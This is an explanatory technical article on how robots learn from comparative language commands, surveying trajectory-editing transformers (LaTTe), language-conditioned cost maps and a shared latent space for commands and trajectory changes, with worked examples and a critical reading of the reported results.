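# Learning a shared space for comparative commands and changes in robot trajectories

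## What a comparative command says, and how it can become a direction

Comparative commands, such as "move faster" or "stay farther from the stove", ask a robot to change something about the motion it has just made. They have meaning only relative to a reference, normally the attempt the person has just watched, whereas an instruction like "pick up the spoon" names a goal that a robot can act on without an earlier motion. Since 2022, roboticists have joined pretrained language models to networks that represent robot motion, so that people can give comparative commands in their own words. Some of these systems correct the current motion. Others use a series of commands to infer a person's general preferences, so that later motions need less correcting.

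A person watching a robot arm carry a bottle of wine across a table, close to a cup, might say "go faster" or "stay away from the cup". *Reshaping Robot Trajectories Using Natural Language Commands* (Bucker, Figueredo and colleagues, 2022) studies nearly the same scene, with a wine bottle, glasses on the table and the command "Stay away from the wine glass".

### What the command leaves open

Both commands give a direction of change without giving its size. A gap of ten centimetres or half a metre between bottle and cup would satisfy "stay away from the cup". People can narrow this down with words like "a bit" or "much". Cliff's 1959 survey, cited in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), showed that adverbs such as "slightly" and "extremely" can behave as stable multipliers of the intensity people perceive in an adjective. A multiplier still needs a quantity to multiply, and for "go faster"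 alone, an engineer has to supply one. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adjusts an assistive arm on spoken request. Its default factor is 2, so "Go slower" halves the speed, and every change is capped at a factor of 3. Wang and colleagues chose 2 because people could notice a change of that size on typical assistive motions. The system also remembers the previous exchange, which it needs to interpret a follow-up such as "A little bit more".

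The size of a change also includes how much of the path it affects. The arm could swerve only in the last few centimetres before the cup, or take a different route from the start. Bucker, Figueredo and colleagues (2022) added a locality factor in *LATTE*, a follow-up to their first system, because the same sentence may call for a small local change in one situation and a long-range one in another. The user sets this factor by hand, rather than the system inferring it from the sentence.

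The command also does not specify what should happen to the rest of the motion. In their first paper, Bucker and colleagues filled this gap with the rule that the new path should keep the original start and goal and stay as close as possible to the original along its whole length. This default is sensible but does not settle every case. A detour around the cup is longer than the straight path, so the arm must either take more time or move faster, and "stay away from the cup" does not specify which the speaker would prefer.

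The same problem is worse when people correct a robot by pushing its arm, because the push also disturbs properties of the motion that they meant to leave alone. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) addresses this by assuming that the person intends to change one property at a time and updating only that one. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) has the person move an object while the robot's motion stays the same, so only the moved object can explain the correction. Speech has an advantage over pushing because the speaker usually names the property that matters.

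### Trajectories, features and rewards

A trajectory is the sequence of positions, or of states and actions, that a robot passes through in one attempt at a task. A feature is a measurable property of a trajectory that a person may care about: its average speed, say, or its smallest distance to the cup. A reward function scores trajectories by how well they fit one person's preferences. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use the common linear form, in which each feature has a weight:

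reward = w · f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

The dot between w and f stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose that f₁ is speed in units of 10 cm/s, f₂ is clearance from the cup in units of 10 cm, and the person's weights are w = (0.5, 2). The arm's first trajectory, A, moves at 20 cm/s and passes 5 cm from the cup, so its features are (2, 0.5) and its reward is 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. Trajectory B moves at the same speed but passes 15 cm from the cup, which raises the reward to 4. Keeping the 5 cm gap and speeding up to 30 cm/s would raise it to 2.5. This person therefore gains more from "stay away from the cup" than from "go faster", and a listener who assumes that people ask for what helps most can learn something about w from the choice of command.

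The linear form is poor at specifying how far to go. If clearance has a positive weight, more clearance is always better, so the best trajectory is the one that stays farthest from the cup, unless another feature, such as path length, penalizes the detour. Researchers still use linear rewards, partly because they make it easy to build a synthetic human, a program with known weights that gives feedback in place of a person.

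### Preference comparisons and the one-bit limit

The usual way to learn a reward function from people who cannot write one down is the preference comparison. A person sees two trajectories and says only which is better. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the procedure with short movie clips, and fits the reward with the Bradley–Terry model. In its original form, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, each item i has a positive strength pᵢ, and a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as e raised to the item's reward R turns this into the logistic function of the difference in reward:

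P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(B) − R(A)))

Chess ratings work on the same principle, since the gap between two players' points predicts who wins. In the cup example, B beats A by 2 points of reward, so the model predicts that the person picks B with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), about 0.88. A trajectory that passed at 6 cm instead of A's 5 cm would lead A by only 0.2, and the predicted probability would fall to 0.55, close to even. To learn the reward function, the computer looks for the one that makes the answers people actually gave most probable.

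An answer with two possible values carries at most one bit, the information in a yes or no when both were equally likely beforehand. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) uses this limit to derive a lower bound on the number of comparisons needed to find a ranking. For n items that differ along d dimensions, the number of possible rankings grows roughly as n²ᵈ, so any method needs at least on the order of 2d · log₂ n comparisons to identify an arbitrary ranking.

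Real answers usually carry less than a full bit. Bıyık and colleagues measure a question's value as the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty when answering. Suppose the robot's model assigns equal probability to two kinds of user, one with weight +2 on clearance and the other with weight −2 because they want the bottle near the cup for pouring. Asking about A and B then yields about 0.47 bits. Asking about 5 cm and 6 cm yields less than 0.01 bits, because neither kind of user answers reliably. Their example of a bad question is whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 m/s. In the model of *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a person who does not attend to the relevant evidence gives a label that carries no information about the difference in reward.

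*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) cites the one-bit limit as a reason to collect commands instead of comparisons. One of its simulated tasks has five features, among them height, speed and distance to a bottle. A person can ask for more or less of each, which gives ten possible commands, so a command can carry up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, though a careless speaker will convey less. The person also watches one trajectory rather than two, and names the feature that matters. With a comparison, the learner has to guess that feature.

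### Embeddings and the encoders that produce them

A computer cannot easily compare a sentence with a trajectory in their original forms. An encoder is a neural network that turns either one into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents it. The dot product of two embeddings is large when they are long and point the same way. Dividing it by both lengths gives the cosine, which runs from 1 for the same direction, through 0 for unrelated directions, to −1 for opposite ones.

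Datasets of robot motions with matching sentences are small, so most projects borrow an encoder that someone else has pretrained on a great deal of text. Three recur in this field:

- BERT reads text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, hid some of the words in books and Wikipedia articles, about 3.3 billion words in all, and trained the network to fill them in from the words on both sides.
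- CLIP links text to images. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained a text encoder and an image encoder on 400 million captioned images, raising the cosine between each image and its own caption and lowering it for every other pairing in the batch. A robot can use CLIP to work out which object on the table "the cup" refers to.
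- T5 takes text in and gives text out. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, pretrained it on about 750 GB of cleaned web text. A robot system can use its internal vectors as sentence embeddings.

Engineers who reuse a pretrained encoder can freeze it, leaving its weights unchanged and training only the new parts around it, or fine-tune it, training its weights further on their own data. In *LATTE*, Bucker and colleagues froze both BERT and CLIP to avoid biasing them toward the small vocabulary of the training commands. But there are also reasons to fine-tune. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the single vector BERT gives for a whole input is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning. A robot also needs "faster" and "slower" to point in opposite directions, and nothing in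 BERT's training on books and encyclopedia articles required that.

A comparative command such as "go faster" describes the difference between two trajectories. It doesn't describe any single trajectory, since someone could say it about a slow motion or a fast one. Training therefore can't place the command near a matching trajectory the way CLIP's training places a caption near its picture.

### Differences that carry meaning

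The idea that differences between embeddings can carry meaning predates its use in robotics. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, trained word vectors on news text and solved analogies by arithmetic. The vector for "King", minus "Man", plus "Woman", is closest to the vector for "Queen". They also tested comparatives, where adding the difference "greater" minus "great" to "tough" should give "tougher". The best of four models trained on the same data got 64% of the grammatical analogies exactly right. The search excluded the words in the question, which removed some likely wrong answers, so this figure slightly overstates the method's accuracy.

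Doughty, Laptev and colleagues applied the idea to movement in *Action Modifiers* (2019). They embedded clips from instructional videos whose narrators used phrases like "quickly rolling our lemons", and learned each of six adverbs as an operation that moves an action's embedding to where the modified action should be. They tested each method on choosing between an adverb and its opposite for a new clip, where guessing scores 0.500. Adding the adverb's ready-made word vector scored 0.735, and adding a vector learned for the purpose scored 0.749. Multiplying by a learned matrix, which can shift different actions in different directions, scored 0.808.

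These results are mixed for robots. One fixed arrow per adverb recovers much of the meaning of "quickly" across actions as different as spreading and mixing, but it does worse than an operation that depends on the starting point. The gap is roughly twenty of the 349 test cases, so its exact size is not very reliable. A later paper, *Learning Action Changes by Measuring Verb-Adverb Textual Relationships* (2023), also treats adverbs as changes to an action, but its model no longer requires the action in a test clip to be labeled or the adverbs to be paired as opposites.

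### Three things a command can become

The most direct use of a command is to produce a new trajectory. The system of Bucker and colleagues takes the old trajectory, the command and the positions of the objects, and outputs a modified trajectory. How much the trajectory changes and what stays fixed depend on the training examples. The system corrects this trajectory without producing a description of what the person prefers.

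A command can instead become a direction in a learned space. Yang and colleagues train a trajectory encoder and a sentence encoder into one shared latent space, so that the command embedding ψ points in the direction of the change the command asks for. If φ is the embedding of the trajectory just seen, the embedding of the improved trajectory should lie at φ + ψ. For example, in an invented two-dimensional space, "go faster" might be (1, 0) and "stay away from the cup" (0, 1). A candidate whose embedding differs from φ by (0.1, 0.4) has a cosine of 0.97 with the cup command and 0.24 with the speed command, so it mainly keeps farther from the cup and moves only slightly faster. Because a reward function can score the point φ + ψ, the same command can also serve as evidence about preferences. This approach assumes that the same direction works from every starting trajectory. The adverb results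 cast some doubt on that assumption, though a trajectory encoder trained for the purpose may shape the space so that it roughly holds.

Other systems turn the command into a change to named features. *ExTraCT* (2024) matches the sentence against written descriptions of hand-coded features, then deforms the trajectory to change the matching feature. The user can see which quantity the robot will change and easily spot a misreading. However, the list of features is limited, and ExTraCT can extract only one feature from each correction, so "go faster but stay away from the cup" requires two corrections.

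### Four kinds of held-out test

All three approaches promise to handle commands beyond those in the training data, but "new" can mean several things. A held-out test withholds something during training and brings it in only when the experimenters measure performance. Four kinds matter for comparative commands:

| Held out | In training | At test |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Stay away from the cup" | "Give the cup more room" |
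| Object | Commands about cups and bottles | "Stay away from the laptop" |
| Feature | Commands about speed and distance | "Hold the bottle more level" |
| Task | Carrying a bottle | Wiping the table |

Success at one kind of generalization is weak evidence of success at the others. Yang and colleagues set aside 75 of 629 sentences for testing in one simulated task, but all 629 describe the same five features, so the test covers only new wording. They also state that their model is limited to feedback about objects in its pretraining data. Doughty and colleagues trained on 65 household tasks and tested on 18 others, which measures generalization to new tasks, but they used the same six adverbs in both.

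A pretrained language encoder helps most with new wording, since its training covered many ways of saying the same thing. Unfamiliar objects are harder, because the system must also locate them in the scene. New features are harder still. If training never required the trajectory encoder to record the tilt of a bottle, the encoder may have discarded that information, and no rephrasing of the command can recover it. One remedy is to have people demonstrate the missing feature. In Feature Expansive Reward Learning, a method that *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* builds on, they guide the robot from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, for example from above a laptop to well clear of it.

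## 2022–2023: Transformers that redraw a trajectory on command

The earliest and most direct of the three approaches uses a network that takes in the old trajectory and returns a new one. Bucker and colleagues built two such networks in 2022. The first, released in March and presented at the robotics conference IROS in October, redraws paths in two dimensions. The second, LaTTe (Language Trajectory Transformer), followed in August and appeared at the ICRA conference in 2023. It works in three dimensions and can also change speed.

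The results of both systems are now out of date. Newer systems pass the command to a large language model, which can write the change as code or, as in Wang and colleagues' system, ask the user a question when a command is unclear. *OVITA* (Maurya, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) criticizes LaTTe for relying on templated commands and not supporting complex ones. But later researchers, including Maurya and colleagues, took test cases from LaTTe's dataset, and the problems that Bucker and colleagues ran into are still useful for judging later systems.

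### From a sentence and a path to a new path

The planar model takes three inputs: the original path, the user's command, and a list of the objects on the table, with a position and a text label for each. The path consists of 100 waypoints with two coordinates each, and a conventional planner has already made it collision-free. For example, the table might hold a phone, a wine bottle and a tower of crystal glasses, and the user might type "Stay away from the wine glass".

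BERT turns this sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. Bucker and colleagues keep BERT's weights frozen, so the sentence gets the same vector in every scene.

CLIP helps to pick out the object. The planar model uses no pictures, so it needs only CLIP's text encoder, which embeds the command and each object's label. The system then computes how similar the command is to each label. Three objects on the table give three scores, and the score for the glasses should be the highest. The system appends these scores to the BERT vector and converts the result into a vector of 256 numbers. It passes on all the scores instead of choosing one object, so the later layers have to learn that a high third score refers to the third object in the list.

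The model first processes the geometry separately. A trained linear layer expands each waypoint's two coordinates into 256 numbers and does the same for each object's position. A transformer encoder then processes the waypoints and objects together. A transformer is a neural network for sequences in which every element can draw on information from every other. Learned weights, called attention, determine how much each element counts. The encoded version of a waypoint can therefore reflect both how close it is to the glasses and where the path goes much later. Transformers normally include steps that rescale their internal numbers, but Bucker and colleagues removed these steps because the network retained the geometry better without them.

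A second transformer, the decoder, receives the language vector and the encoded geometry. It produces the new path one waypoint at a time, basing each on the ones before it. Microsoft, where some of the developers worked, compares this to machine translation, in which a decoder writes a German sentence piece by piece from an encoded English one.

Training works by imitation. The network sees an old path, a command and the objects, and an optimizer adjusts its weights so that its output moves closer to a target path. The measure of closeness is the Huber loss. For an error e in the position of a waypoint, and a threshold δ that the engineer chooses, it equals

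- e² / 2, if e is no larger than δ in size;
- δ(|e| − δ/2), if e is larger.

The loss grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones, so a few badly misplaced waypoints influence training less than they would under a purely squared loss.

The loss compares the output with a single target, although many paths can satisfy the same command, as Bucker and colleagues acknowledge. This can produce a bad path when two good ones lie on opposite sides of an obstacle. If the arm passes to the left of the glasses in half of a set of similar training scenes and to the right in the other half, the prediction with the smallest average squared error runs between the two paths, straight through the glasses. Targets from a consistent planner reduce this risk, since similar scenes will usually get similar detours.

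### Ten thousand synthetic corrections

Collecting robot paths together with people's corrections is slow, so Bucker and colleagues had a program generate 10,000 examples. For each one, the program placed objects at random and computed the original path with A*, a standard search algorithm for finding short routes around obstacles. It then made a second path that obeyed a command such as "stay further away from the bottle", using CHOMP, a planner that bends a whole path step by step to reduce a penalty. The penalty combines several weighted terms, such as one for closeness to obstacles, and the program changed the weights to suit the command.

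The commands used a small vocabulary for moving closer to an object or further away, or for passing to its left or right, in front of it or behind it. Words such as "a bit", "much" and "very" changed the intensity. Only the object names varied widely, with a thousand taken from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Bucker and colleagues relied on BERT and CLIP to supply the synonyms that the examples lacked.

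The weights the developers chose for CHOMP therefore determined how large a change this network learned to associate with "a bit closer." No person checked that the 10,000 target paths were what a speaker would have wanted. A low test error shows that the network has learned to imitate the altered planner, but it does not show that the network understands users.

The developers trained the network in two stages. In the first, they randomly rotated and rescaled the scenes to add variety without new examples. In the second, they trained it further on scenes standardized so that every start was in the lower left corner of the map and every goal was in the upper right.

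### How close the predictions came

On test problems, the planar model reached a loss of 0.002. Bucker and colleagues also computed the loss for a program that ignores the command and copies the original path. That loss was 0.0051, so the model's was about 61% lower. Copying does fairly well because the target is supposed to stay close to the original wherever the command allows.

They also tried a plain fully connected network, which receives all the inputs as one long list and outputs all the waypoints at once. The best of 64 versions reached 0.0025, achieving about 84% of the transformer's improvement over copying. Bucker and colleagues conclude that transformers "drastically improve" performance, which is more than these numbers support. Their transformer also had 10.6 million parameters, compared with the plain network's 2.4 million, so its size may explain part of the remaining difference.

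Example plots suggest that the network learned more than the average direction of a change. In one fixed scene, stronger wording produced a larger shift. When the command was to move closer to the object, the network limited the shift, which kept the path from becoming unsafe. CHOMP's obstacle cost would have limited the shift in the training targets in the same way.

There is much less evidence that the model can handle new wording. Bucker and colleagues gave it commands with words that were missing from the training data, and their pictures of the results show the path changing as it should. They don't report how many commands they tried or what share failed, so the pictures show only that the frozen encoders can sometimes help the model turn a new word into the right motion.

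### The robot bartender

The same paper reports a study in which people used the planar model on a real arm with seven joints. The arm had to carry a bottle of wine to a cocktail shaker and pour, but its original path passed dangerously close to a tower of crystal glasses. Participants had to make the path safer by typing a command, pushing the arm along a better path by hand (kinesthetic teaching), drawing a new path, or setting the planner's obstacle weights with a keyboard and mouse. The model changed only the horizontal path, and the system kept the original heights. Markers on the objects provided their positions, so the robot didn't have to find the glasses by sight.

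Bucker and colleagues interviewed ten people. The ratings in the table run up to 100.

| Interface | Average attempts | Success | Average time | Ease | Safety | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 1.33 | 100% | 81 s | 92 | 92 | 72 |
| Guiding by hand | 1.78 | 56% | 139 s | 88 | 88 | 96 |
| Drawing | 1.89 | 65% | 120 s | 74 | 100 | 88 |
| Programming | 4.00 | 92% | 284 s | 58 | 82 | 48 |

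Language was the fastest interface and the only one without failures. People also found it the most natural, rating it 98 against 78 for guiding the arm by hand. Hand guidance and drawing failed often because people asked for motions that the arm's joints couldn't perform.

The success rates seem to count attempts rather than people. The average numbers of attempts fit nine users better than ten, which would make the success rates 12 of 12 attempts, 9 of 16, 11 of 17 and 33 of 36. The 56% for hand guidance would then be consistent with all nine people eventually succeeding, rather than almost half of them giving up. Twelve successes in twelve attempts could also plausibly occur with a true failure rate of around 20%.

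Language and hand guidance both scored 90 for satisfaction with the final motion, so the advantage of language in this study was speed and convenience. Its weak point was predictability, where it scored 72 against 96 for hand guidance. People who push the arm along a path know where it will go, but after typing "stay away from the glasses" they have to wait and see how the network interprets the sentence, which they may not want to do when the arm is already close to something fragile.

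### LaTTe: height, speed and pictures

In LaTTe, each waypoint has four numbers instead of two: three coordinates and a speed. A user can therefore ask a drone to fly higher or an arm to move more slowly. Microsoft gives the example "Robot, please go a little slower when you pass close to my TV", which combines a change in speed with where it should happen.

LaTTe also replaces the text labels of objects with pictures. CLIP compares the command with an image of each object in the scene, so a person no longer has to name the objects for the robot. The system still needs an object detector to crop the images and supply the objects' positions. For training, the developers collected several images of each kind of object through Bing's image search.

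Bucker and colleagues generated 100,000 examples, ten times as many as before. They made the target paths with force fields instead of CHOMP. A force field assigns a push or pull to each point in space, so a program can turn "stay away from the cup" into a push that moves nearby waypoints outward. The examples are split roughly evenly among three kinds of change: moving in a fixed direction ("go to the left"), changing speed ("go slower"), and changing the distance to an object.

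The locality factor sets the range of the force field. Each training example has its own value, 0.3 on average, which the network receives as an additional input. The test on synthetic data is easier than ordinary use because each command comes with the right locality factor, which the sentence itself doesn't contain. A user has to guess the value, and a poor guess can spoil the result even when the network interprets the command correctly.

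The decoder may output a path that the robot cannot or should not follow, because training only rewards closeness to the targets on average. LaTTe therefore adds a step after the network that adjusts the path to satisfy constraints.

Because the network represents motion only as waypoints, the same model can serve different robots. The LaTTe paper demonstrates this on arms, drones and a six-legged walker, with a separate controller in each case to carry out the path. The waypoint format also limits what a command can change. Each waypoint consists of four numbers, none of which describes tilt, so LaTTe can't carry out "hold the bottle more level".

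### Small errors and wrong directions

On LaTTe's test data, the mean squared error was 0.00234, 46% lower than the 0.00437 from copying the original trajectory. Taking square roots to return to the scale of distances gives about 0.048 and 0.066, a reduction of 27%.

A smaller version of LaTTe did no better than copying on mean absolute error, with 0.0272 against 0.0271. A network can beat copying on mean squared error but not on mean absolute error, because squaring gives large errors much more weight. For example, if a command requires ten of a path's 100 waypoints to move by 0.2 and the rest to stay put, copying the original path gives a mean absolute error of 0.020 and a mean squared error of 0.0040. A network might make most of the requested change, leaving an error of 0.05 at each of the ten waypoints, but also shift each of the other ninety by 0.02. Its mean squared error would be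 lower than copying's, at about 0.0006, but its mean absolute error would be higher, at 0.023.

With 10,000 examples, the planar model reduced the loss by 61% relative to copying the original trajectory. LaTTe had 100,000 examples but made a smaller relative gain over copying, reducing squared error by 46%. These percentages can't show what the extra 90,000 examples contributed, because they use different loss functions and LaTTe had the harder problem of also learning a third dimension and speed.

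Average error also doesn't show whether an edit went in the right direction. If the command is "stay away from the cup" and the network moves a few waypoints slightly toward the cup, the average error stays low because most of the new path is still close to the target path. *ExTraCT* raises this objection and reports a re-test on LaTTe's dataset that checked only the direction of each change. LaTTe got 93% of the fixed-direction commands right, but only 53% of the commands about distance to an object, where guessing would get about half. LaTTe had probably trained on many of the test examples. This is a serious weakness, since keeping a robot away from things is one of the main reasons to correct it.

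### What people thought of LaTTe's changes

Bucker and colleagues also tested LaTTe with ten people. When the commands used the training vocabulary, the new trajectory was better than the original in 66% of cases and worse in 8%. When participants made up their own commands, it was better in 46% and worse in 24%.

Of the free commands, 48% contained words that were not in the training data. If the 46% success rate covers all the free commands, and those with only familiar words did as well as the prepared ones, then commands with unfamiliar words would have improved the trajectory in only about 24% of cases and made it worse in about 41%. If the 46% covers only the commands with unfamiliar words, the pretrained encoders coped with new words somewhat better than this calculation suggests.

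On either reading, the comparison mixes new wording with new requests. People who make up their own commands may use an unfamiliar verb for a familiar change, but they may also ask for a change that was not in the training examples, such as circling an object twice. A better language encoder would help with the unfamiliar verb, but the new change also needs a path of a shape that the decoder was not trained on. The study still makes performance on new wording look worse than the planar paper's pictures do, and it is better evidence because it counts the failures.

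### Commands without a vector of their own

Neither network maps a command to a vector that represents the requested change. BERT gives each sentence a fixed vector, but this vector describes the text, and no part of it corresponds to a distance or direction of motion. The decoder combines it with the waypoints and object positions over several layers, and the change appears only in the finished path.

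Subtracting the old path from the new one gives a displacement for each waypoint that applies only to that scene. The command "go closer to the cup" moves the waypoints left if the cup is to the left of the path, and right if it is to the right. Adding the displacements from the first scene to a path in the second would move the robot away from the cup.

This dependence on the scene is partly a strength, as it was in Doughty and colleagues' adverb experiments. A transformer that takes the whole path and all the objects as input can fit the width of a detour to the space available.

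The drawback is that nobody can combine or compare commands without applying them to particular paths. To apply both "go slower" and "stay away from the cup", a user can run the network twice and feed the first result back in, but the order may affect the outcome. To check whether the network responds the same way to "give the cup more room" and "stay away from the cup", a developer has to try both sentences on many scenes and compare the paths. With the command embeddings of Yang and colleagues, the developer could compare the two sentences directly.

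### Corrections as costs for a planner

Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, found another way to combine corrections. Their network produces a cost map instead of a path. The map assigns a cost to every position in the workspace, as seen from above, and a planner then looks for a motion with a low total cost.

A robot planner of this type already has costs to minimize. One part comes from the task, such as the distance to the goal, and another keeps the robot within its joint limits and away from collisions. Sharma and colleagues add a part for the correction:

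total cost = task cost + base cost + C × M

C is the predicted cost map and M is a mask, a second map that ideally contains only ones and zeros. For "stay away from the bottle", C falls with distance from the bottle's centre, which steers the planner away from it, and M is 1 everywhere. For "go to the left of the bottle", M is 1 only along a path that leads there.

The mask also determines how long the correction lasts. If the mask is 1 everywhere, the system treats the command as a constraint and keeps it for the rest of the task, along with any earlier constraints. Otherwise, it treats the command as an intermediate goal. The planner follows the map to that goal, then resumes the original one. This lets a user guide the robot around an obstacle with a series of commands.

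The network makes a separate, simpler map for speed. In the training data, this map has the same value everywhere: 0 for "speed up", 1 for "slow down" and 2 for no request about speed. The map can't express how much faster or slower the robot should go, so the rest of the system has to set the amount.

Sharma and colleagues trained the network in simulation on 100 scenes, each containing two of four objects: a box of crackers, a bottle of bleach, a can of Spam and a bottle of mustard. The instructions came from templates with varied descriptions of the objects. Some examples had a ready-made cost map as the target. For others, the target came from a demonstrated path, and the cost at each point was the remaining distance along it. A frozen CLIP model encoded the command and the image. The trained part was a U-Net, a network that takes in an image and outputs a map with the same layout.

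The main result is that corrections in words resolved most planning failures. The planner looks only a limited distance ahead and sometimes gets stuck behind an obstacle, because every way out first leads farther from the goal. This happened in 6.4% of the simulated problems. The robot reached the goal in 81% of these cases after one correction and in 93% after two. Success over all the problems rose from 94% to 98% with one correction and 99% with two.

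These figures measure whether the robot arrived within 20 pixels of the goal on the map, not whether it moved the way a person preferred, which is what Bucker and colleagues asked their participants. A hint such as "go to the right of the box" can help a stuck planner reach the goal even if the speaker wouldn't have chosen the resulting path.

A harder test gave the planner no goal coordinates, so it had to work out where to go from the command's wording alone. It solved 69% of the problems that it could normally solve, compared with 58% without the mask and 33% without the camera image. Commands to change speed always worked and "stay away" worked in 95% of cases, but "left of" worked in only 45% and "behind" in 20%. The success rate for "left of" fell from 82% on short paths to 12% on long ones. Comparative commands were thus among the easiest for this system, perhaps because they require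 no continuous path to a new place.

Sharma and colleagues also tested new phrasings and objects on a real arm. With new phrasings and synonyms for the known objects, the robot completed the task in 17 of 20 setups. It succeeded with 4 of 10 objects that it hadn't seen in training (cups, a plate, a fork and a ketchup bottle) and failed with a screwdriver, a candle, a book, a banana, a pepper can and a pen. When unfamiliar objects were only in the background, it succeeded in all 15 trials. The samples are small, but the results fit the expectation that new objects are harder than new words, especially for a network that learned to locate things from only four products.

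In the tests on the real arm, the planner checked for collisions only with the table. It relied on the language-based cost to avoid the other objects, so an error in the map could make the arm hit one. The maps did contain errors. Some masks had gaps or ran past the edge of the image, and with two identical objects in view, the network drew a path to each.

Costs can be added together, so the planner can account for both "go slower" and "stay away from the glasses" when it searches for a path. Developers can also inspect a map before the robot moves to see where the network has placed high costs. But the map describes one workspace with its objects in their current positions. If someone moves the bottle, the network has to produce a new map from the same sentence.

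## 2024: Training a space in which commands point along trajectory differences

At the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2024, Yang and colleagues presented a shared latent space in which each command's vector depends only on its words and points in the direction of the requested change. Bucker and colleagues' transformers and Sharma and colleagues' cost maps instead tie each command to the scene in front of the robot.

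*Optimizing Robot Behavior via Comparative Language Feedback* (Tien, Yang and colleagues, March 2024) had tested the idea on one simulated arm. The November paper added a second simulated arm and a real one. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method and includes some training settings that the November paper omits.

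### Sentences that describe a difference

Each training example is a triple of a trajectory A, a trajectory B and a sentence that describes the change from A to B. If B is faster than A, the sentence might be "Move faster". If B is also lower, the same pair can appear again with "Move lower".

The sentence expresses no preference. As Yang and colleagues point out, "move faster" is a correct label for this pair even if users want the robot to move slowly. People can agree that a trajectory is faster while disagreeing about whether it is better, so one dataset can work for users with opposite preferences. The system learns each user's preferences in a later step. People would agree less often about a word like "carefully", which the training sentences avoid.

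In the simulated experiments, a program produced all the labels. Yang and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to train controllers for each arm, with different reward weights so that one might favour speed and another height. They then recorded trajectories of 500 time steps from these controllers. For each pair of trajectories, the program compared a short list of hand-written features and attached sentences describing how the features changed from one to the other. Pairing produces many examples from a few hundred recordings, since the 359 training trajectories for one arm can form 64,261 different pairs.

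The two arms come from Robosuite and Meta-World, two packages for simulating robot manipulation.

| | Robosuite | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A Jaco arm picks up a cube, with a bottle on the same table | A Sawyer arm pushes a button at the side of a table |
| Features | Height, speed, distance to the bottle, distance to the cube, success at lifting | Height, speed, distance to the button |
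| Trajectories | 448 | 324 |
| Split into training, validation and test | 359, 44, 45 | 260, 32, 32 |
| Sentences | 629 | 660 |
| Split into training, validation and test | 480, 74, 75 | 492, 84, 84 |

The sentences started as handmade lists of 40 for Robosuite and 60 for Meta-World, which the language model GPT-3.5 expanded with paraphrases. Some of the originals are awkward, such as "Move taller". The Meta-World list is more varied and includes "Give wider berth to the button". It also contains pairs such as "Don't go down, instead go up" and "Don't go up, instead go down", which use the same words for opposite requests.

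As Yang and colleagues stress, training the encoders doesn't require hand-designed features, because the networks never receive the feature values and the labels could come from people rather than a program. But in these experiments the features determined which sentences existed and which trajectory pairs they went with, so training encouraged the encoders to learn only about those five or three properties.

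### From 500 time steps to one vector

The trajectory encoder processes one time step at a time. In Robosuite, its input at each step is a camera image, 25 measurements of the arm's own state and the action the arm takes. A neural network turns these into a vector.

This design follows *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021). Most earlier methods for learning rewards from preference comparisons learned only the weights of hand-coded features. If the features left out something the user cared about, no weights could make up for it. In a driving scenario, Katz and colleagues trained a neural network to learn additional features from the comparisons themselves. Yang and colleagues also use a network that extracts features from each step, but they train it with sentences, which identify the property that differs between trajectories.

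Tien and colleagues average the vectors of all the steps in a trajectory to get a single embedding φ. Averaging suits the features in these experiments because the labelling program adds up each feature over the trajectory. When every trajectory has 500 steps, ranking by the sum or by the average gives the same order.

For some commands, an average is the wrong measure. Suppose one trajectory passes 1 cm from a cup for a tenth of its steps and stays 50 cm away for the rest, while another stays 20 cm away throughout. The first has the larger average distance, about 45 cm, but a person who says "stay away from the cup" would probably prefer the second. The network could instead output a number at each step that is high only when the gripper is very close to the cup. The average of that number would measure how much of the time the gripper is that close. However, labels based on total distance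 don't train the network to do this.

### The alignment loss

For a triple with trajectory embeddings φA and φB and command embedding ψ, the loss is

alignment loss = −log sigmoid(ψ · (φB − φA))

The sigmoid is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the logarithm is natural. Yang and colleagues interpret the sigmoid's output as the probability that a person would use this sentence for this pair.

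In an invented two-dimensional space, suppose that φA = (0.2, 0.5), φB = (0.6, 0.4) and the vector ψ for "faster" is (1, 0). The difference φB − φA is (0.4, −0.1), and its dot product with ψ is 0.4. The sigmoid converts 0.4 to a probability of 0.60, which gives a loss of −log 0.60, or 0.51. A model that has learned nothing would have a dot product of 0, a probability of 0.50 and a loss of 0.69. The optimizer can reduce the loss by moving φB to the right, moving φA to the left, or turning ψ toward the difference between them.

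The dot product also matches Bradley–Terry, because it equals ψ · φB − ψ · φA, the difference between two linear rewards with weights ψ. Each triple is therefore a preference comparison with a single known criterion, given by the sentence. If the sentence is "faster", the faster trajectory is preferred, and training finds the weights that best predict these preferences.

Unlike CLIP's loss, the alignment loss uses no mismatched pairs, so if the data contained only "faster" and "higher", the sentence encoder could give both the same vector. Opposite commands prevent this because when B is faster than A, "Move slower" correctly labels the change from B back to A, and the loss on that triple is lowest if "slower" points the opposite way from "faster".

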